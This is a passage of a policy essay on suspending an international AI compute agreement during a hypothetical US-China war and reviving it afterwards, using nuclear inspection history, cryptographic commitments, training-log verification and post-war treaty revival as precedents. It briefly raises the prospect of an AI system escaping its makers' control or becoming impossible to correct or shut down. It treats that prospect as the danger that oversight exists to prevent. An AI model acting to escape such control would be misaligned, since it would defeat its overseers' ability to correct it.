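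Commitments still make lying harder. A government that can edit its records after the war can wait to see what the other side has found out, then write a history that fits. If it must publish a code every month, it has to invent any false log during the war, before it knows which engineers will talk or which electricity bills will survive. A single contradiction could then discredit the whole series.

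A government might also refuse to open its logs, or say that bombing had destroyed them. The agreement could require each party to store an encrypted copy of every log with the caretaker secretariat and keep the key at home. Bombing would then be no excuse as long as the key survived. If a government refused to provide the key, inspectors still could not read the log, but everyone could see who had refused.

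Belligerents might be willing to publish the codes, because doing so would cost almost nothing and would give the enemy no locations or technical secrets. Opening the logs when they are due would be harder, because they might describe training methods that a government considers a military advantage.

Philippe and colleagues designed a partial answer to that problem for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start. For North Korea, such a list would also be a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Under their scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list on the first day but reveal it one site at a time.

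The proposal divides a map of North Korea into 151,200 points, about a mile apart. Each point has its own cryptographic commitment, which covers either the facility there or the fact that there is none. A computer hashes these commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single code remains. North Korea would publish only that final code. It could later reveal one point, along with the few intermediate codes that link it to the final one, without disclosing anything about the other points. Each entry could also have layers, so that inspectors learn a facility's type first and its contents just before a visit.

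The scheme helps inspectors look for omissions. If they suspected a site, they would name its coordinates and ask North Korea to open the entry for that point. If the site was on the list, they could inspect it later. If the entry showed nothing there, they would ask for a special inspection. The risk of getting caught this way would encourage North Korea to list everything at the start, but only if it expected inspectors to get access, because the scheme cannot replace a physical visit.

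An AI agreement could use the same structure for data centres built during the war. A belligerent could commit to a full list every month and reveal the sites in stages after the armistice. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, proposed escrow as a way to get reluctant governments to declare their arsenals early. Their reasoning is even stronger in wartime, when governments have more reason to keep locations secret.

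### Checking what a training run used

A log of a training run may be false even if nobody has altered it. It might list a smaller run than the one that took place, or leave out training data about weapons. Computer scientists have worked on ways to check such a log against the finished model.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, ask the developer to hand over the training data, the code and copies of the model's weights saved at intervals. Repeating the whole training run would take too much computing, so an inspector reruns a short stretch from one saved copy and checks whether it leads to the next. A second test relies on a model's brief memory of data it has just seen. Each saved copy should do unusually well on the data that the training log lists immediately before it, and if it does not, the log is probably false. In their experiments,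 these checks caught many kinds of forgery, including all the attacks known from earlier research.

These checks could show that a declared model came from the declared run, but not that the developer had trained no other models. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes addressing that problem with software built into the chips, which would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Inspectors could later examine a sample of chips and try to match each snapshot to a declared run, treating any snapshot without a match as evidence of a secret run.

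A government fighting the United States would probably not leave American monitoring software on the chips that ran its military models. If it erased the software from every chip, inspectors would know, but they would learn nothing about what the chips had computed. The first method is more likely to still work after a war because it needs only files that developers often save anyway. The agreement would have to require developers to keep those files throughout the war, and they could be very large.

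### When inspectors lose track

Nuclear inspectors have long experience of returning after a gap. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert their nuclear material to make them. It aims to maintain "continuity of knowledge", meaning that it can show at any time that material it has already checked has not been changed or moved. Cameras and seals help it do this between visits. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors need to remeasure less of the material if the cameras and seals show no disturbance. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to check the material itself, although the break does not prove that anyone has removed anything.

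Some of the agency's seals contain a battery-powered circuit that records each opening. Before going home, AI inspectors could put similar seals on chips, mainly those that a party had already agreed to retire. A government at war would want to use most of its other chips, and would have to remove a seal from a busy data centre within weeks. When inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, they have to rebuild the baseline from documents, interviews and new measurements.

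South Africa is the most encouraging case. It built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October, it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material but did not mention the bombs. Inspectors spent more than a year examining records from the country's enrichment plants before President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993. They then got much wider access to weapons sites and staff. In September 1993, about two years after receiving the inventory, the agency reported that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

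South Africa destroyed many of its weapon designs but kept the operating records that let inspectors calculate how much uranium its plants could have made. Above all, its government wanted the world to believe that the programme was over.

In Iraq the work took much longer. The 1991 Gulf War ended on 28 February, and the IAEA made its first postwar inspection in May under a UN Security Council resolution that Iraq had to accept. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks moving equipment away. In September, Iraqi officials held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it had found documents about the weapons programme.

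Iraq also secretly destroyed weapons and equipment that summer without keeping adequate records, so it could not later prove what it had destroyed, even when it was telling the truth. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan, Iraq handed over a large store of hidden documents. The IAEA did not say that it had a coherent picture of the nuclear programme until October 1997, nearly six and a half years after the first inspection.

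Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for nearly four years. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly because they believed Iraq had resumed its nuclear programme during the gap. Their investigators concluded the next year that it had not. A dormant AI agreement would face the same danger, since a government can comply and still have no way to prove it.

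An agreement between the United States and China is unlikely to give inspectors the powers they had in Iraq, which depended on Iraq's defeat and a united Security Council. If both governments survived the war, inspectors would see only what each was willing to show them.

### Iran since June 2025

In Iran, inspectors still cannot return to most of the sites they need to see. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

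The IAEA had an unusually good baseline for Iran's enriched uranium. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025. About 441 kg of this was enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of those 441 kg. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025), Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, notes that it has an accurate count of the tagged cylinders that hold the uranium. The 60% material could fit into as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long.

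The legal argument that followed resembled the one over Ukraine and the mine ban. In July 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran argued that its inspection agreement contains no rules for wartime. The agency replied that nobody could suspend the agreement under any circumstances. A dormancy clause might have given the two sides something more useful to discuss, such as when inspections should resume.

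Iran and the IAEA temporarily got around the dispute in Cairo on 9 September 2025 by agreeing on procedures for visits. Iran also promised a report on the bombed sites, but the agreement set no deadline for it. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran that autumn, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 20 November, the agency's board passed a resolution asking for a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

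The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and all inspections stopped. The agency returned to Bushehr in June, but Iran told it nothing about any other facility. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but inspectors could not tell what the vehicles carried.

The agency's latest report, sent to governments on 13 November 2026, describes little progress. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The only inspection in the previous quarter was at Bushehr, from 12 to 15 September. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that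 Iran told the agency talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening new attacks. Iran also repeated that it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed.

Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). By then, inspectors had not checked the highly enriched uranium for 17 months. The agency aims to be able to detect within one month if a country diverts enough of this material for a bomb.

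Even with access, inspectors would face sites that Rauf describes as littered with rubble, possible unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds. Iran itself may struggle to work out how much uranium the strikes scattered. Rauf recommends that the agency's experts help Iranian staff recover and sort the material, and expects the work to proceed in phases.

In June 2022, three years before the strikes, Iran removed monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) says it will not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors cannot reconstruct years of unrecorded manufacturing as confidently as they can weigh the uranium they find.

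A supplier country may be able to keep some inspections going during a war. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant, and Rauf says that Russia insisted on inspections there in 2025 because its cooperation agreement with Iran required them. A neutral country that sold AI chips to a belligerent could similarly require inspections of the data centres that used them. Those data centres would probably be civilian, so inspectors would still miss the most worrying sites, but they would keep some contacts and some practice.

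Iran is an imperfect guide to a war between the United States and China. Its enemies attacked the programme that inspectors were monitoring, and it already had a long dispute with the agency. Still, the two countries might bomb each other's data centres too. Each would then have the same reason as Iran to hide its surviving sites while it feared another attack.

### What inspectors could find after a war over AI

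AI chips are easier to trace than trained models. Scher and colleagues would look for the chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence gathering, challenge inspections and tips from employees. Most of that evidence would survive a war. A large data centre also needs a building, a power connection and a cooling system, which satellites can photograph.

To check the chips at declared sites, inspectors would not have to count every one. The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for the number of items to sample:

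n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items on the list, D is the number of missing items that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the risk they accept of finding none of them. Suppose a country declares 5 million chips, and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 1,000 are missing. With β at 0.05, they need to check 14,956 chips chosen at random. If each pair of inspectors could check 200 serial numbers a day, the caretaker secretariat's eight inspectors could finish in about 19 working days, plus travel.

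But even 100 missing chips could matter. If 16 H100 chips need two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap, 100 could reach it in about four months. To find a gap that small with the same confidence, inspectors would have to check 147,564 chips, which would take the same team about nine months. They would also have to decide whether missing chips had been stolen, moved or bombed. A government could easily blame an air strike for the loss of chips it had hidden, so inspectors would want to recover serial numbers from the wreckage. Sampling from a list would still miss any chips that were never on it.

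It is harder to find out afterwards what the chips did during the war. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, like the secret American one in the invented war, would take 10,000 H100 chips about 23 days. If the country had 5 million such chips, the run would use about 0.006% of its available computing time between the first suspension and the armistice. Nobody could find a run that small by comparing national electricity use with declared training. By contrast, one bomb's worth of uranium would be nearly a tenth of Iran's missing stock, since the IAEA counts about 42 kg enriched to 60% as enough for a bomb if it is enriched further.

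Inspectors would therefore have to look inside individual data centres. Job schedules, cooling records and saved copies of weights might show that thousands of chips had worked together for weeks. Engineers who had helped with a secret run could describe it, if they felt safe enough to talk. The monthly commitments would then be useful, because inspectors could compare this evidence with logs that the government could no longer change.

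The times below are rough estimates for a country that cooperates. All except the estimate for the basic chip sample assume a larger inspection force than the caretaker's eight people.

| Question | Main evidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Satellite images, power connections, opened site lists | Weeks |
| Are the declared chips there? | Serial numbers, supplier records, wreckage | One to nine months |
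| Does a declared model match its log? | Commitments, saved weights, repeated training | Weeks to months for each model |
| Were there secret training runs? | Data centre records, interviews, whistleblowers | One to two years, with doubts remaining |
| Do hidden copies of a model exist? | Interviews, intelligence, chance discoveries | Possibly never |

Planners could reasonably allow two years for the first four questions together, based on South Africa, though its programme was much smaller than either AI power's would be. A government that obstructed inspectors, as Iraq did, could make the work take much longer, and it would be building new models in the meantime.

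Copied weights are the hardest problem. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could show inspectors the original, delete it in front of them and keep a copy in a safe. The copy would give off no radiation, and it would use no electricity until someone ran it. Running it for many users would require a lot of chips, so inspectors who controlled the large data centres could limit how widely anyone used it. They could not rule out use by a small number of people, or a later attempt to improve the model.

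New training methods leave even less evidence to find, because a researcher can remember the main idea. Scher and colleagues propose to enforce their research limits through interviews and whistleblowers. These might reveal that a laboratory had made a breakthrough, but its staff would still know the method. Inspectors would do better to measure how much computation the method saves. The parties could then lower the training cap to match, without establishing who invented the method or when. The laboratory would have to disclose enough for them to measure the improvement, and its government would have a strong incentive to understate it.

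## Restarting an agreement when the war ends

Inspectors can rebuild a baseline only after their governments have put the agreement back into operation. The model clause would restart it automatically, ninety days after hostilities end. Most governments that wanted to revive old agreements after the two world wars had no such clause. Instead, they listed the old treaties in a peace treaty, made ratifying the peace treaty count as ratifying another agreement, or moved an old institution's work to a new one.

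### Lists in the peace treaty

Articles 282 to 295 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles between Germany and the Allies dealt with prewar treaties. The U.S. Department of State's *Section II.—Treaties (Art. 282 à 295)* reprints these articles with notes on the negotiations. Article 282 named 26 groups of multilateral conventions that Germany and the Allies would apply to each other once the peace came into force, including those on submarine cables, the Suez Canal, white phosphorus in matches, birds useful to farmers and the pitch to which orchestras tune. Economic and technical conventions not on the treaty's lists would not apply between them.

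Some conventions resumed only with conditions. Germany could return to the postal and telegraph conventions only if it promised not to refuse special arrangements with new states. It also had to obey provisional radio rules that the Allies would write. Any new radio convention concluded within five years would bind Germany even if it refused to join the talks.

Article 289 dealt with treaties between Germany and a single Allied country. Only the Allied government could choose which of these to revive, and it had six months to notify Germany. The treaties it named came back into force on the date of the notice, and the rest were at an end.

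The German delegation wanted every multilateral treaty in force in 1914 to resume when peace came, and the parties could decide later which ones to change or end. The delegation called the duty to accept postal, telegraph and radio conventions in advance "incompatible with the dignity of an independent people". For bilateral treaties, it proposed that either side could identify provisions that no longer worked and that special commissions would settle the matter.

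The Allies answered that they could not let Germany keep all the treaties it had imposed on its allies and defeated enemies for its own advantage. They promised not to divide treaties so that one side kept only rights and the other only obligations, but they alone would choose which treaties to revive. The draft of 7 May 1919 would have bound Germany to a new radio convention whenever the other countries concluded one, but the Allies added the five-year limit after Germany objected. The next radio convention came in November 1927, almost three years after the limit had passed, and Germany joined it.

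The German plan was closer to a dormancy clause, because a treaty would have returned unless somebody acted to end it. Article 289 instead ended a two-country treaty unless the winning side chose to revive it, and the Allies revived comparatively few. The State Department's notes record revivals by only five countries: Belgium, France, Britain, Greece and Italy. Britain sent its notice on 25 June 1920, about two weeks before the deadline. Under the same rule, an AI agreement between only the United States and China would end if the winner did not want it, or if the winner's diplomats were too busy to act within six months.

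The victors used the same method after the Second World War. Under Article 44 of Italy's 1947 peace treaty, printed in the UK Treaty Series (1948), each Allied power again had six months to say which two-country treaties it wanted to keep or revive. It had to register those treaties with the United Nations, and all others ended. The 1951 peace treaty with Japan gave the Allies a year to choose, and a treaty they named took effect three months after the notice. In a declaration signed with the treaty, Japan also said it would resume its rights and obligations under the multilateral treaties it had belonged to in September 1939. The German delegation had asked for roughly the same thing in 1919, although Japan still had no say over its two-country treaties.

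A peace treaty that lists the agreements to restart binds only the countries that join it. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The signing of the San Francisco Peace Treaty* (2023), 45 Allied countries and Japan became parties to the 1951 treaty, but the Soviet Union, China and India did not. South Korea wanted to join but could not, because the Allies did not count it as one of them. Taiwan could be excluded in a similar way after a war over its future. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an AI agreement would need its cooperation, but Beijing would almost certainly refuse to attend a peace conference that treated Taiwan as a state.

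### Ratification by attachment

The Allies also used the Versailles treaty to bring a stalled agreement into force. Twelve governments had negotiated the first international opium convention at The Hague in 1912 and invited the other countries of Europe and the Americas to sign it. Its terms, reprinted in the UK Treaty Series' *The International Opium Convention, 1912, and Subsequent Relative Papers* (1921), stated that it would come into force three months after the last signatory had ratified it, so any one government could hold up all the others. In June 1914, weeks before the war began, a third conference arranged a special protocol for putting the convention into force without waiting for every signatory to ratify it.

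Article 295 of the Versailles treaty removed the obstacle in four steps:

1. A country that ratified the peace automatically ratified the opium convention and signed the special protocol.
2. The French government sent the Dutch government, the convention's depositary, a certified record of who had ratified the peace.
3. The Dutch government treated that record as if each country had deposited a separate ratification.
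4. Each country had twelve months from the start of the peace to pass the laws that the convention required.

A Member of Parliament asked whether a country that had already ratified the opium convention would also count as having signed the special protocol, and the minister, Harmsworth, replied that it would (Hansard, 1919).

Article 295 brought the convention 34 more ratifications. Renborg, the former League drug official, thought the article an interesting innovation in international law. It worked partly because governments had already agreed on the convention's text, so nobody at the peace conference had to negotiate about opium. It also helped that few governments would have rejected a peace treaty to avoid regulating morphine.

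The attached convention was weak, however. Several provisions required governments only to use their "best endeavours", and there was no provision for international supervision. The League of Nations' advisory committee on opium did not meet until May 1921. Binding export controls came only with the Geneva convention of 1925, which took effect in 1928.

Attaching an AI agreement to a peace treaty also makes it depend on that treaty's approval. The US Senate refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, but this did little harm to opium control because the United States had already ratified the 1912 opium convention separately. An AI agreement that existed only as an article in a peace treaty would fail if the Senate rejected the treaty over its terms on Taiwan. The drafters should therefore let countries ratify the AI agreement separately as well.

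Attachment would best suit a text that the parties had signed before the war but not yet ratified. Suppose the United States and China had signed a protocol in 2031 lowering the training cap, and the Senate had not yet approved it when the war began. A single article in the armistice or peace treaty could bring it into force. If the text had been only a draft, diplomats would have to finish it while also arguing about prisoners and borders.

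### Transfer to a successor

The League of Nations still had a lawful budget, a Secretary-General and a headquarters in 1945, but the Allies replaced it. It had failed to prevent the war, the United States had refused to join it, and it had expelled the Soviet Union. To revive it, the Allies would have had to persuade those two countries, their strongest members, to enter it.

Embarrassment also played a part. According to Auberer's *Digesting the League of Nations* (2016), the founders of the United Nations feared that even mentioning the League would spoil the new organisation's start. The League's representatives at the San Francisco conference of 1945 had what one observer called "a very rough and difficult time". Walters, a former League official who wrote its history, thought the leaders preferred to see themselves as planning the future rather than reviving the past.

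Most of the League's practical work nevertheless continued. According to Mumby, the League's last Assembly met in April 1946 and closed the organization for every purpose except winding up its affairs. The United Nations bought the League's Geneva headquarters and other fixed assets for more than 46 million Swiss francs. In August and September it also took over the economic, health and drug-control work. Most of the officials doing that work joined the United Nations, and many stayed at the same desks. Auberer cites a figure of about 200 League officials moving to the United Nations in 1946.

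The drug treaties needed more than a change of employer, because their texts gave duties to League bodies that were about to disappear. Governments dealt with this in the United Nations' *Protocol amending the Agreements, Conventions and Protocols on Narcotic Drugs* (1946), which they opened for signature on 11 December 1946. It transferred the League's functions as follows:

- The Permanent Central Opium Board and the Drug Supervisory Body carried on with their existing members until the amendments took force, and a UN council could fill vacancies on the Board.
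- The UN Secretary-General took over the duties of the League's Secretary-General immediately.
- A government could join by signature alone if it did not need approval at home.
- The amendments to each treaty took force once a majority of its parties had joined the protocol.
- If the new World Health Organization was not ready in time, its interim commission would do its share of the work.

Requiring only a majority was a great improvement on the 1912 convention, which had to wait for every signatory. The UN General Assembly (1946) also recommended that governments apply the protocol before it came into force. According to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 36 countries signed on the first day and two more signed before the commission's first session ended on 13 December. The General Assembly had asked for a plan in February, so the whole legal transfer took ten months. By then the Board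 and the Supervisory Body had been working for seven years, during the war and after it, and they could continue under the protocol.

An AI agreement might need a similar transfer if the war had ruined its reputation. For example, American voters might believe that the training cap had let China catch up, and refuse to support anything with the old name. A successor could take over the chip register, the inspectors and the test records under a new name. Between 1941 and 1944, former League officials in London prepared for a successor to the League by writing a report on how to run an international staff. Auberer shows that they also wanted to defend their own record, but the founders of a new body would probably still want such a report, even if it was biased.

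The danger is that the successor might belong to one side. "United Nations" was the wartime name of the Allies. Some parties to the drug treaties were not UN members in 1946, so the drug commission had to ask the Economic and Social Council to find a way to bring them into the protocol. The network of government AI institutes would be an obvious choice to do an AI agreement's technical work, but China does not belong to it. If the caretaker secretariat's staff and files went there, Beijing could reasonably say that its wartime enemies now ran the inspections.

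### Court clauses after the court had closed

A rule that transfers a defunct institution's role to a successor can revive an obligation years later. Before the Second World War, many treaties sent disputes to the Permanent Court of International Justice, a League-era court that closed in April 1946. Article 37 of the statute of its successor, the International Court of Justice, sends these disputes to the new court if the treaty is still in force and the countries involved have accepted the statute.

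Belgium and Spain had a treaty of this kind from 1927, but Spain did not accept the statute until it joined the United Nations in December 1955. When Belgium sued Spain over a bankrupt electricity company in which Belgians held shares, Spain argued that the clause had lapsed with the old court, so Article 37 had nothing to transfer in 1955 (International Court of Justice, *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited (Belgium v. Spain); Preliminary Objections*).

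The judges rejected this argument in 1964. The International Court of Justice's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* explains that countries joining later must have known that their admission would reactivate some of these clauses. The clause between Belgium and Spain therefore had no court to hear a case for more than nine years, then became usable again without a new agreement between the two governments.

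In 1959 the same court had reached the opposite result, deciding that Bulgaria's acceptance of the old court's authority did not revive when Bulgaria joined the United Nations. That case concerned a declaration by one government and a different article of the statute, but the two problems were similar enough that the opposite answers are a good reason to write the rule out in full. An AI agreement could provide that any reference to its inspectorate means whichever body the parties later put in its place, even for a party that accepts the new body years after the others.

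The 1964 judgment also helps a government that temporarily stops using its rights. Belgium had withdrawn an earlier case against Spain to allow negotiations, then brought a new one when the talks failed. Spain said the withdrawal had ended the claim for good. The International Court of Justice (1964) held that the withdrawal had ended only the first proceedings, and that Spain had to prove that Belgium had given up anything more. The ruling concerned court procedure, so it would be only loosely relevant to an arms agreement, but a government that paused inspections to get a ceasefire could cite it if the other side later claimed that the government had abandoned its right to inspect.

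### The draft that the United Nations disregarded

The League's drug officials had almost finished another agreement when the war began. Their existing treaties limited how much morphine and heroin factories could make, but not how much opium farmers could grow. According to Renborg, a draft convention on opium production was ready in all its essentials by 1939. He complains that the United Nations "chose to disregard" it and took a different approach. Governments did not agree on a protocol limiting production until 1953, and it came into force only in March 1963.

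Renborg had run the League section responsible for the draft, so he may have overestimated how close it was to agreement. He also concedes that circumstances had changed greatly by the end of the war. Neglect of the draft explains at most part of the delay of roughly seventeen and a half years after the war, because ten of those years passed between the signing of the 1953 protocol and its entry into force. If the United Nations had adopted the League's text in 1946, governments might have been just as slow to ratify it.

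Governments had signed and ratified the older drug treaties, officials in many countries already applied them, and the United Nations took them over within months. But the 1939 draft had no signatures and no national officials whose daily work depended on it. If a caretaker secretariat spent a war drafting a new training cap, its draft would likewise be easy to ignore unless the agreement gave it some status in advance, for example by requiring the Executive Council to vote on it at its first postwar meeting.

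At its first session, the UN drug commission also postponed an item on drugs outside the existing treaties until the next session. That was sensible, because it had to organise itself first. A restarted AI council would be tempted to postpone discussing training methods invented during the war, but these could be the most urgent item it faced.

### How long revival took

The revival lag is the time between the end of fighting and the day an agreement's obligations or inspections operate again. The table lists the lag for several cases, along with the first meetings of some of the bodies involved. For the First World War, the lag starts at the Armistice of 11 November 1918. For the Second, it starts at Japan's formal surrender on 2 September 1945, except for the peace with Italy, where it starts at the German surrender in Europe on 8 May 1945.

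| Event | Date | Time since fighting ended |
|---|---|---|
| Versailles takes force with its list of conventions | 10 January 1920 | 14 months |
| Britain revives selected treaties with Germany | 25 June 1920 | 19 months |
| League opium committee first meets | 2 May 1921 | 30 months |
| UN drug commission first meets | 27 November 1946 | 15 months |
| Postal congress opens | 7 May 1947 | 20 months |
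| Italian peace treaty takes force | 15 September 1947 | 28 months |
| Revised postal convention takes force | 1 July 1948 | 34 months |
| Japanese peace treaty takes force | 28 April 1952 | 80 months |
| Opium production protocol takes force | March 1963 | about 210 months |

None of these events came within a year of the end of the fighting. The model clause allows ninety days, less than a quarter of the shortest time in the table. After the hypothetical war over Taiwan, inspections would resume in September 2034 under the clause, but not until August 2035 if they were delayed as long as the Versailles conventions were. Nuclear inspectors reached Iraq within three months of the end of the 1991 Gulf War, but only because the Security Council had ordered a defeated country to admit them.

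The later dates exaggerate some of the gaps. People could send letters abroad long before July 1948 because the postal convention of 1939 was still usable. Changing the rules took 34 months. The United Nations' *The Universal Postal Union* reports that the 1947 congress worked through 821 proposals and produced 23 legal texts, which governments then had a year to prepare for. A committee that the 1939 congress had created to study transit charges could not meet during the war, and the 1947 congress gave its replacement until 1950 to report. The drug treaties also kept operating in many countries, so the commission's first meeting in November 1946 marked the return of political oversight more than of controls.

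An AI agreement could therefore restart in two stages. The old obligations could return first, and quickly if nobody had to renegotiate them. Amendments would follow, and would probably take a year or more. The drafters should resist delaying the first stage until the amendments are complete, even if the old training cap has become too generous, because inspectors inside data centres would at least learn what cap the parties now needed.

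### Who invites the defeated power

The victors of 1945 decided when their former enemies could return. The postal congress of 1947 suspended the membership of Germany, Japan and Korea. A final protocol to the new convention allowed them to rejoin "when the time is considered opportune by the responsible authority", which in practice meant the powers that occupied them. No defeated country had a seat at the first session of the UN drug commission, which spent part of that session planning stricter controls for Japan and Korea.

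The postal union kept all three excluded countries on its list of members and let them return without applying as new ones. The exemption mattered because the same congress had just tightened the rules for admission. Since 1878 a country had been able to join by notifying Switzerland, but now it needed the approval of two thirds of the members. Without the exemption, Germany would have had to seek votes from countries it had recently occupied.

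Excluding Germany from the postal union did the other members little harm, but excluding China from an AI agreement would defeat its purpose, since China is one of the two countries whose training runs the agreement exists to limit. The United States might still want to exclude a defeated China for a year or two, as punishment or to use readmission as leverage in the peace talks. During that time the agreement would restrict the United States and its allies while China trained whatever models it could.

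The agreement should therefore state that suspension never ends a party's membership and that a party needs nobody's approval to return. Under the model clause, the council meets in the depositary's capital without further invitation, so the two enemies don't have to settle who invites whom. They would be likely to quarrel over that if the war ended in stalemate. Two nuclear powers would probably stop fighting well before either could occupy the other, and both might then claim to have won.

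The rule would not help if the war left it unclear who governed one of the parties. In 1945 Germany had no government to invite. If the war brought down the Chinese leadership and two groups claimed to succeed it, Switzerland would have to choose between them or leave the seat empty. Inspectors could perhaps make local arrangements with whoever controlled each data centre, but nobody could promise that a later government would respect them.

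### Whether victors would limit their own systems

New arms limits in peace treaties have usually applied only to the losers. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy limited its army to 185,000 soldiers and 65,000 military police, its tank force to 200 heavy and medium tanks, and its air force to 200 fighters and reconnaissance aircraft. It banned new battleships, aircraft carriers and submarines. Under Article 51, Italy could not possess, build or test atomic weapons or guided missiles. The United States, which had used two atomic bombs eighteen months earlier, signed the treaty without accepting any limit on making more. The restrictions had no end date, and Italy could change them only with the agreement of the Allies or, once it had joined the United Nations, the Security Council.

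An American victory could produce an AI version of Article 51. China would have to stay under the cap of 10^24 FLOP and admit foreign inspectors, while American laboratories could train models of any size. This would reduce the danger from American companies racing a Chinese rival, but not the risk that an American model escapes its makers' control. The exemption might even increase that risk if the government treated victory as proof that its largest models were safe to use.

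Victors have sometimes limited themselves. The five powers that agreed to the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 had all been on the winning side in the First World War, and they limited their own battleships because they feared an expensive race with one another. But if the United States won a war over Taiwan, it would have no ally with AI laboratories comparable to China's, so its motive for limiting itself would have to come from fear of its own systems. That fear would compete with gratitude for what those systems had done in the war.

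The drug treaties are more encouraging. Britain, France and the United States wrote harsh new terms for their enemies after 1945, but they remained bound by the drug limits they had accepted before the war. Those limits already existed, so keeping them needed no new sacrifice. A victorious government could have escaped them only by leaving a treaty it had long supported. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would likewise have to give twelve months' notice and state its reasons to escape the cap. If the old agreement had ended and the United States were writing a new one, it could exempt itself from the cap.

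I think this is the best reason to preserve a dormant agreement instead of planning to negotiate another after the war, though there is little evidence for it. The victors gave up very little by accepting drug limits, because their war plans had never relied on surplus morphine. A cap that forced the winner to switch off its most capable military model would be a much harder test.

### A ceasefire without a peace treaty

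Revival by list and revival by attachment both depend on a peace treaty, and many wars end without one. The Korean armistice of July 1953 recommended that governments hold a political conference within three months. They met in Geneva in April 1954, but the talks on Korea ended that June without agreement, and there is still no peace treaty. An AI agreement that had to wait for a similar conference to produce a treaty could stay dormant for decades after the fighting stopped.

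Governments can restore relations without a peace treaty. The Soviet Union did not join the 1951 peace treaty with Japan, and the two countries have never signed one of their own. In October 1956 they signed a short joint declaration that ended the state of war and restored diplomatic relations, but left their dispute over the islands north of Japan unsettled. This was slow, coming eleven years after the war, but it shows that enemies can separate practical business from a territorial dispute.

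The drafters of an AI agreement could write a similar document in peacetime and keep it ready to attach to an armistice. One page would be enough for it to:

- confirm that the agreement is still in force and that both sides remain parties
- give the date on which each suspended obligation resumes
- guarantee safe travel for inspectors
- declare that signing it changes nothing about who owns what territory or who started the war

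The final item would let both governments sign without Beijing appearing to accept Taiwan's independence or Washington appearing to accept its conquest. If they could not agree even on this page, the model clause would still restart the obligations ninety days after the armistice. But signing it would make it much harder for either government to argue later that the war had ended the agreement.

A ceasefire also leaves both sides afraid that the war will start again. The Chinese military would not want American inspectors to visit its surviving data centres while American bombers were still on alert, just as Iran has resisted inspections under the threat of new attacks. The parties could begin with the obligations that reveal the fewest targets. On the first day, each could return to the training cap and resume publishing its monthly commitments. Each could give the caretaker secretariat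 its national chip total in the second month and admit inspectors in the third, starting with civilian sites the other side already knew about. The most secret military sites would come last, and a government that felt unsafe might refuse to open them at all.

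## Whether revival would come too late

If inspectors returned to American and Chinese data centres three months after a ceasefire, they would be early by historical standards. They would still be too late if either government had already built an AI system that nobody could correct or shut down. A revival can help prevent that only if:

D + L < T

D is the length of the war, L is the revival lag, and T is the time from the start of the war until someone builds an uncontrollable system. A dormancy clause and a caretaker secretariat mainly shorten L. They have almost no effect on D, and they affect T only if the belligerents respect whatever limits stay in force during the war.

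### A simple timing model

Nobody knows D or T in advance, so planners have to work with probabilities. The simplest assumption is that the war is equally likely to end in any month, however long it has lasted, and that the system is equally likely to appear in any month. Statisticians call waiting times of this kind exponential. Suppose that the average war lasts d years, the average wait for the system is t years, and neither affects the other. The chance of reviving in time then takes three steps to work out:

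1. The war ends at a rate of 1/d per year, and the system arrives at a rate of 1/t. The chance that the war ends first is its share of the combined rate, which simplifies to t/(t + d).
2. The system must also not arrive during the revival lag. The chance of that is e^(−L/t).
3. Multiplying the two gives the chance of reviving in time: e^(−L/t) × t/(t + d).

The table assumes an average war of three years. It compares an 18-month lag, which would have been fairly quick after either world war, with the three months in the model clause.

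| Average wait for the system (t) | Lag of 18 months | Lag of 3 months | No lag at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 19% | 25% |
| 2 years | 19% | 35% | 40% |
| 5 years | 46% | 59% | 63% |
| 10 years | 66% | 75% | 77% |

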